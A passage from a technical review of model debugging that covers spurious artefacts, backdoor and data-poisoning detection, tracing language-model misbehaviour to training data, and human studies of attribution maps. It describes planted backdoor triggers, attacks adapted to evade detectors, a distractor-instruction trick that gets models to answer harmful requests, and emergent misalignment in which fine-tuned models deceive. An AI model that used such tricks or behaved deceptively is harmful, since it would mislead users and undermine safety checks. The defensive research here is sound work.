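A model can learn misleading cues from a training set even if nobody has tampered with it. If many pictures of garbage trucks come from the same website, the model can learn to use that site's watermark as a clue for "garbage truck". *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) studies such artefacts. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the examiner's body language.

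Methods for finding backdoors can fail on these artefacts. Anders and colleagues added the same small grey patch to two versions of CIFAR-10. In one, they put it on 25% of the aeroplanes and left the labels correct. In the other, they put it on 10% of all pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to "aeroplane". Spectral signatures found the relabelled pictures with an AUC of 1.0, but did little better than chance at finding the patched aeroplanes in the first version, with an AUC just above 0.5.

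An aeroplane with a patch still has wings, so its activations can look much like those of other aeroplanes, while a relabelled frog shares only the label with them. The perfect result for the backdoor is still surprising. Relabelling 10% of all pictures in a ten-class data set as "aeroplane" would leave about half of that class poisoned, and the calculation above predicts that the score should do badly then.

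To find artefacts, Anders and colleagues extended Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had developed earlier. It groups pictures by what the model relied on:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture in a class.
2. Link each map to the most similar ones, and divide the resulting network into clusters with few links between them.
3. Measure how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them. Rank the classes by this separability score.
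4. Have a person inspect the most separate clusters and decide whether the shared feature is a legitimate clue.

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2.

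SpRAy found most of the planted artefacts in a test on handwritten digits. For each digit, Anders and colleagues trained a model on data in which 20% of the examples of that digit had a distinctive colour. The clusters separated clearly for six of the ten digits. Five of those six models relied heavily on the colour, and their accuracy fell below 30% when every test digit was coloured. SpRAy missed the colour artefact in the eights, although the model trained on coloured eights often labelled other coloured digits as eights.

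The researchers then analysed a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These are some of the artefacts they identified:

| Class | Shared feature |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Almost identical lids, seen from the same angle |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and another watermark in the corner |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
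| Stole (a type of shawl) | Mannequin heads |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

A high separability score was a good sign that a class contained an artefact, but some of the 20 lowest-ranked classes contained artefacts too. Within a class, the most separate cluster was not always the artefact. For swimming trunks, the two most separate clusters contained good examples, and the artefact, a cluster of upper bodies, came third. Automatically deleting the most separate cluster would have removed useful pictures and kept the artefact.

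In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the artefact was coloured plasters. A classifier that relies on plasters, which aren't part of the lesion, could misdiagnose a patient who isn't wearing one. In a data set of faces, the artefact was shirt collars, which are an unreliable clue to a person's sex.

### Suppressing an artefact

Deleting every affected picture would also delete good examples of the class, so Anders and colleagues developed two alternatives. One adds the artefact to pictures of all classes and continues training the model. If watermarks appear on cartons, dogs and bicycles, they no longer help the model recognise cartons.

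The other method leaves the model's weights alone and adds a correction at one layer. It first trains a simple linear classifier to distinguish pictures with the artefact from those without it, which gives a direction v of length 1. It then replaces the activations a with

a − v(v · (a − z))

where z is the average for pictures without the artefact. If v = (0, 1), z = (2, 0.5) and a picture's activations are (3, 4), the correction changes them to (3, 0.5). The artefact's strength returns to its normal level, and the other activation stays the same.

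On ImageNet, further training made the model clearly less sensitive to the carton watermark and a jigsaw pattern. With the jigsaw pattern added to all test pictures, an ordinary fine-tuned model's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected model's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The correction made almost no difference for garbage trucks because their watermark had little effect on accuracy to begin with.

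The direct correction also seemed to work for the mannequin heads. Adding their direction to the activations lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and the correction raised it back to 0.87. But the researchers added and removed the same direction, so the recovery doesn't show that the direction represents mannequin heads. They also checked attribution maps, and these showed the model relying less on the heads after the correction.

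The attribution maps revealed a problem with another artefact in the same class, rounded corners. The pictures with rounded corners all showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so the linear classifier could not separate the two features. At a deeper layer, the correction mainly reduced the model's reliance on the stole, which the model should use.

Measured accuracy can't settle whether a correction worked. If the test pictures contain the same watermarks as the training pictures, a model that ignores watermarks may score lower even though it would do better on new photographs.

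### When the assumptions fail

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SpRAy can only find faults in images that the defender has. A company that downloads a finished model may never see its training set, and its own clean images won't contain the trigger. To find it, the company would need a method that examines the model itself, such as counterfactual attributions.

SentiNet needs a localised trigger, because it has nothing suitable to cut out if the trigger is a filter over the whole picture. Clustering doesn't need one, and SpRAy found many of the coloured digits because the researchers kept separate attributions for each colour channel. But small triggers can also be hard to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean pictures are hard to separate by their activations when the trigger is subtle,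 such as a single pixel.

Removing the smaller cluster works only if poisoned pictures are a minority of their class. If they are the majority, the defender removes the clean pictures instead. Exclusionary reclassification may also fail, because the new network would still learn from the poisoned majority. SpRAy has a similar problem when a natural artefact appears in most pictures of a class, since the odd cluster may then be the pictures without it. Very small groups are also hard to find, because a few pictures may not form a distinct cluster.

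Activation clustering also assumes that a backdoor produces a distinct group of activations, which may not be true if the backdoor arose without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested silhouette scores on backdoors that its detectors had found in ordinary models. The scores for clean image sets overlapped with those for sets with the trigger, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with the trigger.

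### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Attacks have become harder to detect since researchers introduced activation clustering and spectral signatures in 2018. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks with invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture, and one that also makes the activations less conspicuous. These attacks undermine visual checks and searches for unusual clusters.

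Attackers can also adapt to a known defence. Pang and colleagues adapted one attack to each of four defences, and it became much more effective against all of them. The four did not include activation clustering or spectral signatures, but the platform contains an attack designed to make the activations of clean and triggered pictures indistinguishable. In that attack, the attacker controls the training process, which is more power than Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker would have.

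A team with access to its training data can still use explanation methods to look for simple backdoors and natural artefacts. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the data are clean, especially if an attacker could have known which checks the team would run.

Researchers were still working on spectral signatures in late 2025, now for models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack configuration it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. It also warns that developers could prefer the poisoned model to a clean one, so choosing between models by their ordinary test results could increase the risk of using a poisoned one.

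## Tracing a language model's unwanted behaviour to its training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures group training images by label and then flag unusual images in each group. This doesn't work for most chatbot training data, because each example pairs a prompt with free text rather than one label from a fixed list. An engineer can instead start from an unwanted behaviour and trace it back to the training examples that caused it.

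### The filter-and-retrain test

The workflow has six steps:

1. Observe the behaviour and collect prompts and responses that show it.
2. Represent the behaviour as a list of numbers. The list can be a gradient, which describes how training on the bad responses would change the model's parameters. It can also be a direction in activation space, which describes how the bad responses differ from good ones inside the model.
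3. Compute a similar list for every training example and score the example by how well the two lists match.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples or correct them.
5. Retrain the model, starting from the version that had not yet seen these data.
6. Measure how often the behaviour still occurs, and test general abilities such as mathematics.

Retraining is necessary because a high score may only mean that an example resembles the behaviour. Suppose a chatbot is rude to customers, and the highest-scoring training examples are 500 angry complaints. The complaints may have taught the model to be rude, or they may just share words with its output while the rudeness comes from curt replies elsewhere in the data. If the model is just as rude after retraining without the complaints, the other data were enough to cause the problem.

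Training on fewer examples can change a model's behaviour whichever examples are missing, so the engineer also needs to train a comparison model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed. It is better to train each version several times, because chance differences between runs can be large. The test of general ability guards against a repair that prevents harmful answers by making the model useless, for example by making it refuse every request.

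### A fault in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied this workflow to OLMo 2, a language model from AllenAI, which publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions so outsiders can repeat the training. They studied the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage. Each of its 378,341 examples contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Twenty language models wrote the responses and GPT-4o graded them. The response with the highest grade was used as the accepted one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest.

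Xiao and Aranguri didn't specify a fault in advance. They searched for changes in behaviour as follows:

1. Take a real user's prompt and record the model's response before DPO, r₀, and after it, r₁.
2. Run both responses through the earlier version of the model and average the activations over each response. The difference, ā(r₁) − ā(r₀), describes how the behaviour changed.
3. For each training pair, compute the same difference between the accepted and the rejected response, ā(r⁺) − ā(r⁻).
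4. Measure the cosine similarity between every prompt's difference and every training pair's difference.
5. Group the prompts and pairs that have similar patterns of similarity, and have a person read the groups.

In an invented example, a model has two activations, and the first is high when a response complies with a harmful request. The model refused one such request before DPO and complied afterwards, so the prompt's difference is (2, 0). A training pair whose preferred response complies and whose rejected response refuses has a difference of (3, 0), which has a similarity of 1 to the prompt's difference. If the refusal is the preferred response instead, the pair's difference is (−3, 0) and the similarity is −1. A pair whose responses differ only in formatting has a difference of (0, 2) and a similarity of 0.

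One group of real prompts showed that the model had learned to use more bold text, and another showed that it had learned to give longer replies to greetings. Direct counts confirmed both changes. For example, the average number of bold markers per response rose from about 1.1 to 6.1. A third group contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. In the matching training pairs, a harmful answer was wrongly marked as accepted and a refusal as rejected.

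Xiao and Aranguri used this group to identify a fault they call distractor-triggered compliance. The model refuses a harmful request when it appears alone, but sometimes complies if the request ends with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts, and 7.63% were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO. In a larger version of OLMo 2, the rate was 25%. Standard safety tests can miss this fault because they usually present harmful requests without such instructions.

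Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the training pairs by their similarity to a single direction in the model's activations. To compute this direction, they found 150 prompts that produced harmful responses only after DPO and only with the added instruction, then averaged the activation differences for these prompts. Adding the direction to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses to such prompts from 0% to 29%.

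### Removing pairs, switching them and removing their sources

Xiao and Aranguri tried two repairs on the highest-ranked pairs. They either removed the pairs or switched them, so that the rejected response became the accepted one. They compared their ranking with a gradient-based method called LESS, a language model that judged how toxic the responses were, and random selection. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining:

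| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Activation direction | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs (about 8% of the data) chosen with the activation direction reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching them reduced harmful responses by 78%. But switching 30,000 random pairs also reduced them by 35%, presumably because it weakened everything the model learned from DPO. It is therefore better to compare switching the chosen pairs with switching random ones, and the difference is still large (1.7% of responses were harmful, versus 5.0%).

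The ranking of the methods is less certain. Random removal gave results between 6.7% and 8.2% with no clear trend, so chance differences between training runs may be over a percentage point. The published margins of error reflect differences between prompts, not between runs. At 30,000 removals, the activation direction beat the toxicity judge by only 0.7 points. At 3,000 removals the judge did better, so a team that wants to delete as little as possible might prefer it.

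Removing pairs did not damage general ability much. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.5% originally, 72.9% after 30,000 removals and 68.2% after 30,000 switches. The share of safe requests that the model refused rose from 6.8% to 9.2% with removal and to 11.2% with switching. Switching random pairs had similar side effects, so these effects probably come from switching itself.

Removing whole sources reduced harmful responses the most. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each source model's accepted responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed every pair with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. Harmful responses fell by 85%, to 1.2%, with a variant that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately and keeps the best match. With the averaged direction, the rate was 2.3%.

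The 85% figure is hard to interpret because this repair removed much more data. The four models had written 92,622 of the accepted responses, about a quarter of the total, and only 1,130 of these were in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a comparison that removed four source models at random. The toxicity judge selected four other models, and removing those lowered the rate to 3.0%. The harmful preferences may therefore have come from many sources.

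Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which the first two methods used but the toxicity judge didn't need. For that search, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the added instruction, from each of two versions of the model. Another language model then graded the 3.2 million responses. Every repair also required a new DPO run.

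### Gradients or activations

A gradient has one number for each parameter, which means billions of numbers for each training example. An activation vector usually has only a few thousand. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that the two approaches are related. They begin with the influence formula and replace the loss on a test example with the strength of a concept, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". If v is the concept's direction and a the activations, the strength is f = v · a. In the notation used earlier for influence functions, each unit of extra weight on training example z changes this strength by about

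−∇f(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where x′ is a test input. This is Concept Influence. It addresses a weakness of ordinary influence functions, which often favour training examples that share words with the test response. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to conspiracy theories and crime.

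Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula. Leaving out the Hessian and the other parameter-level terms gives an approximation called projection difference:

v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here y is the training response to prompt x, and y′ is the response the model would write without further training. Leaving out y′ as well gives the vector filter, v · a(x, y). These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

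| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times for the first two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

The vector filter is fast but can flag examples that have no effect. Suppose a training response and the model's own response to the same prompt both have a flattery strength of 5. The vector filter gives the example a score of 5, while projection difference gives it 0. The second score is more useful because the example would not make the model more flattering. Xiao and Aranguri's method resembles projection difference but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

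Gradient methods can also be made much cheaper. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compress the gradient at each layer to a matrix of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximate the matrix as the product of two lists, u and v. This takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where the sum covers the layers. The method, SimpleLoRIF, uses only the last four blocks of the network, so the backward pass can stop early. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Xiao and Aranguri's gradient ranking took 128 hours on one H100 for fewer than half as many examples, but used a much larger model. The choice of model may therefore matter as much for cost as the choice between gradients and activations.

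### Finding poisoned fine-tuning data

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), which joins two lists from one layer for each example. The first list contains the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how those activations would have to change to produce that response. RepT scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its joined list and that of a bad test response.

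Li and colleagues planted three kinds of bad data in ordinary instruction data. In the first, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful. In the second, 250 of 5,000 had a backdoor, which changed the tone of the response whenever the prompt began with "TY". In the third, 100 of 1,000 contained a false fact, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat showed the harmful and backdoor behaviour in at least 99% of tests and repeated the false facts in about 80%. The table gives the percentage of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked:

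| Planted data | Random selection | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5 | 5.6 | 42.5 | 99.6 |
| Backdoor | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 99.9 |
| Silver as "Na" | 10 | 34.7 | 17.7 | 93.9 |
| Korea in place of Canada | 10 | 27.6 | 21.5 | 92.0 |

RepT did similarly well on two other models. When the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. RepT can also score each token of a training example. For the false fact about silver, it highlighted "Na", so an engineer could correct the symbol instead of deleting the example.

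These planted data were probably easy to find, because all the backdoor examples start with the same two letters and all the examples about silver share a subject and a wrong answer. Once someone has seen the bad response, a simple text search might find most of the planted examples. The six methods that Li and colleagues compared with RepT all use parameter gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether RepT beats a text search. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier research in which a word-matching program equalled or beat influence methods at tracing facts.

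The main experiments also measure whether RepT finds the planted examples, not whether removing them repairs the model. Removing them probably would repair the model in these experiments, because models fine-tuned on clean data almost never showed the planted behaviour. In real data, however, an example can look like the known bad ones without having much effect on the model's behaviour.

An engineer may want to find poisoned examples before anyone has seen the trigger. Kowal and colleagues tried this with a sleeper agent similar to the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used. They used model diffing to find features that were new after fine-tuning, then ranked the training data by its influence on those features. The ranking separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946 (1 is perfect). This is a better test of discovery than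 starting from a triggered response, although the model had only 33 million parameters.

Poisoned examples are also much rarer in large data sets. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that attackers need a nearly constant number of them, whatever the size of the data set. In Li and colleagues' backdoor test, 250 examples were poisoned, or 5% of the total. If those 250 were in a set of 939,343, a detector that flagged only 1% of the clean examples would raise about 9,400 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be false, as with rare adversarial inputs.

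### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow subject of the fine-tuning. They had fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, nor did models whose training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

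Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution, because a text search for deception would not find insecure code. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained biased opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had a language model grade how "evil" the retrained model's answers were.

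Removing the highest-scoring examples made the model less evil on all four data sets, and Concept Influence worked best. The methods that needed less computation did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice did. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. The ranking also changed when the researchers measured sycophancy instead, with projection difference doing best on the opinions and the medical advice.

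Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each version. A language model graded the answers to 44 questions:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
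| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard is a separate program that classifies text as safe or harmful. Twelve retraining runs are stronger evidence than one, and these show that influence scores contain information about cause that harmfulness ratings miss. In another test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated the good from the bad with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence functions, but filtering with WildGuard did not reduce misalignment any more than filtering with influence functions did. Being better at finding bad examples therefore does not necessarily make a method better at finding the ones that contribute most to misalignment.

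The same results show that filtering can do little when harmful examples are widespread in the training data. After the researchers removed the most influential fifth of the examples, about 40% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all 5,900. If almost any few hundred examples can cause the problem, an engineer has to remove nearly all of them to prevent it.

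Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some examples more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by these qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence. Training on only the least influential fifth also taught the narrow task less well, with bad answers on the original subject at just under 80% rather than about 95%. Some of the difference in influence may therefore reflect how easily a model learns from an example in general.

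Reddy and colleagues tested whether the gradients of insecure code resemble those of the unrelated harmful answers. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In a misaligned version of Mistral Small, similarity to the harmful answers separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.865. In a misaligned Qwen model, the AUC was only 0.604. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance. An engineer could use this signal to investigate a model that has already gone wrong, but it would have given little warning beforehand. The researchers did not remove any of the code and retrain, so their results don't show that the insecure code caused the harmful answers.

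The scores may also be specific to one model. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's data with other models' influence scores usually changed its behaviour less than filtering with its own. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen to score the insecure code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, well below chance, so the secure examples usually ranked above the insecure ones.

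### Harm from examples that look harmless

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's safety training. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant conversations, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest, the instruction-following score was again 67 and the evil score was 0.8. Models trained on less of the data were generally less evil, so the smaller dataset may partly explain the lower evil score.

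Reddy and colleagues did a larger test on Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 instruction examples. They used SimpleLoRIF to compare each example with 43,469 unsafe responses from another data set, removed the closest 20% and trained several models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

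| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Gradient filtering gave the best result for every model, and scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative drop for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The success rate of an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points. The filtering scores for all four models came from a single small Qwen model, so the signal transferred better here than in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues suggest that general safety damage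 is a more direct signal, and so less specific to each model.

However, a high score was poor evidence that any single example was at fault. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, including plain refusals of harmful requests. These refusals probably scored highly because of their subject, since a refusal to help with a crime closely resembles an answer that does help. The filter also removed simple greetings and a disproportionate number of mathematics solutions with Python errors. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive and propose removing only the solutions with errors, then retraining to see whether attacks become less successful.

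Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 38.0% to 35.0% when 5% of the data was removed, to 33.7% at 10% and to 30.3% at 20%. At 40% it rose to 39.0%, perhaps because the filter had started to remove examples that made the model safer. An engineer can't tell from the scores how much data to remove, and so has to retrain the model at several levels.

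## What happens when people use explanations to judge predictions and models

Filtering the data and retraining can test a diagnosis without anyone reading an explanation. But much of debugging depends on a person reading an explanation and deciding whether to accept a prediction, correct a label or release a model. Explanations don't always improve these decisions, and sometimes they lead people to believe a wrong prediction.

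### Adversarial images

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people accept the label that an attack produces. They altered ImageNet pictures from 20 classes, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. For each altered picture, five crowd workers judged whether the model's new label was relevant. In another round, held three days apart from this one, workers saw only the eight patches that LIME rated most important.

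Agreement with the attack's label rose from 22.01% for whole pictures to 30.80% for the LIME patches. Stock and Cisse also give error rates under a stricter rule, which accepts a label only if at least four of the five workers agree. These rates imply a rise from about 17% to about 23%.

Stock and Cisse consider this a benefit. They found that the patches often showed an object that supported the label. In one example, the attack changed the label from "jeep" to "ambulance" by shifting the model's attention to areas such as a red cross on the vehicle. Such a label is at least understandable, so the mistake should do less harm to the user. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, although many show several objects. When the researchers showed workers the ordinary mistakes of a classifier with the same design, all five workers accepted the model's label for 39.76% of the pictures. Some of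 the agreement with adversarial labels may therefore have little to do with the attack.

The same result also means that workers caught fewer errors when they saw only the explanation. They rejected 69% of the attack's labels, compared with 78% when they saw the whole picture. Stock and Cisse mention pictures in which the patches made labels such as "torch" and "honeycomb" seem plausible, although the whole picture did not support them. LIME selects patches because they favour the predicted label, so showing only those patches hides the evidence against it. For example, someone who sees the red cross but not the jeep has little reason to doubt the label "ambulance".

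The experiment can't separate the effect of LIME from the effect of hiding most of the picture, because it had no group that saw either eight random patches or the whole picture with the LIME patches outlined.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special expertise to judge whether a classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the whole picture, the label and the model's confidence, and most people also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two were attribution maps: GradCAM, which uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the model's confidence. The third was a map of the most conspicuous object, which contained no information about the classifier. The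 fourth was the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label.

A third of the test pictures had correct labels, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third were adversarial. The table gives the average share of correct judgements:

| Shown in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
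| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar pictures than with GradCAM or the object map. On dog breeds, the similar pictures and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly less accurate than they were with no explanation. All the dog-breed scores were poor. Because two-thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, more than any of these groups.

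The results for adversarial pictures followed the same pattern. When people saw similar training pictures, they correctly rejected 75.07% of the wrong labels on adversarial ImageNet pictures, about four percentage points more than with the confidence score alone. On adversarial dog pictures, the confidence score alone worked best, and explanations tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

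Whether similar training pictures helped or misled people probably depended on how alike the classes look. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The training pictures made the mistake obvious because real lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern. But if the model confuses a Gordon setter with a mountain dog, the training pictures show dogs that most people can't tell apart from the one being classified. An attribution map often just highlights the dog's body instead of the feature that identifies the breed.

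Attribution maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the others to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and those who also saw a map were right up to 88.77%. But the map of the conspicuous object helped by a similar amount, so some of the benefit may come from drawing people's attention to the object, which doesn't require an explanation of the model.

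Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used GradCAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar pictures. On adversarial pictures, the GradCAM group got 32 out of 46 right and the other group got 47 out of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No experts worked without an explanation, so we can't tell from this test whether either kind helped them.

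Researchers often score an attribution map automatically by how well it matches a box a person has drawn around the object. Three such scores would not have predicted which maps helped people, because their correlation with people's accuracy was never above 0.22.

### Models with planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), asked people to judge whole models. The 54 participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason. One model was sound and the others had these faults:

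- **Misleading backgrounds.** The background of a training picture gave away its label.
- **Wrong labels.** The training data contained labelling errors.
- **Reset weights.** Random numbers had replaced the weights in the network's top layer.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The test pictures showed breeds that the model had never learned.

Before testing people, Adebayo and colleagues measured whether the maps contained a signal of each fault. For the background fault, they trained a classifier on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned the wrong cue. They then used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background.

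The similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.70, and all but two methods scored at least 0.44. Similarity to another ideal map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. These higher scores are less impressive because the researchers weighted that ideal map by each method's own output for the empty background. Still, the maps in their examples visibly emphasised the background.

For the label fault, the researchers trained a model on data with 10% of the labels flipped. For each mislabelled picture, they compared this model's attribution map with one from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested, so the maps would give a reviewer little help in finding labelling errors. A plausible reason is that an attribution map shows which parts of a picture influenced the prediction, and a bird is in the same part of the picture whether its label is "bird" or "dog".

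Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods stayed almost the same when researchers reset the weights in the upper layers of an ImageNet classifier. An engineer who relied on these maps could conclude that a broken network was working normally.

The unfamiliar inputs produced a signal that people probably couldn't see. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to two models, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The models' gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only about 0.001. A program could detect the difference by comparing the rankings, but a person comparing the maps by eye might think both models worked the same way.

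These are the median ratings that participants gave, with their main reason for rejecting a model:

| Fault | Gradient map | SmoothGrad map | Integrated gradients map | Main reason for a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 | Unexpected explanation |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 | Wrong predictions |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Participants also rejected the models with reset weights and those given unfamiliar inputs, again because the predictions were wrong.

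Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predicted labels and failed to identify defective models from the maps. For three of the four faults, though, participants didn't need the maps because they could see that the model was mislabelling dogs. The fourth fault, misleading backgrounds, is more informative because the predictions probably looked right. Most participants in that case said the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, and with two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower than for the sound model. The attribution maps therefore partly succeeded, although some participants still recommended the model. All the participants saw maps, so the study can't show how they would have rated this model from its predictions alone.

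The researchers point out that their participants may have relied on labels because they could recognise dog breeds. People who judge medical scans without medical training would find it harder to spot a wrong prediction.

The background fault was also easy to see because it covered a large, separate part of the picture. In a 2022 follow-up, which Chen and Talwalkar (2023) cite in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations may be ineffective for detecting spurious correlations the user doesn't know about. In debugging, the user usually doesn't know the fault in advance. An engineer who already suspects the background can check whether the maps highlight it, but one who doesn't might accept the sky as a reasonable clue for a bird.

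### Similar examples and wrong labels

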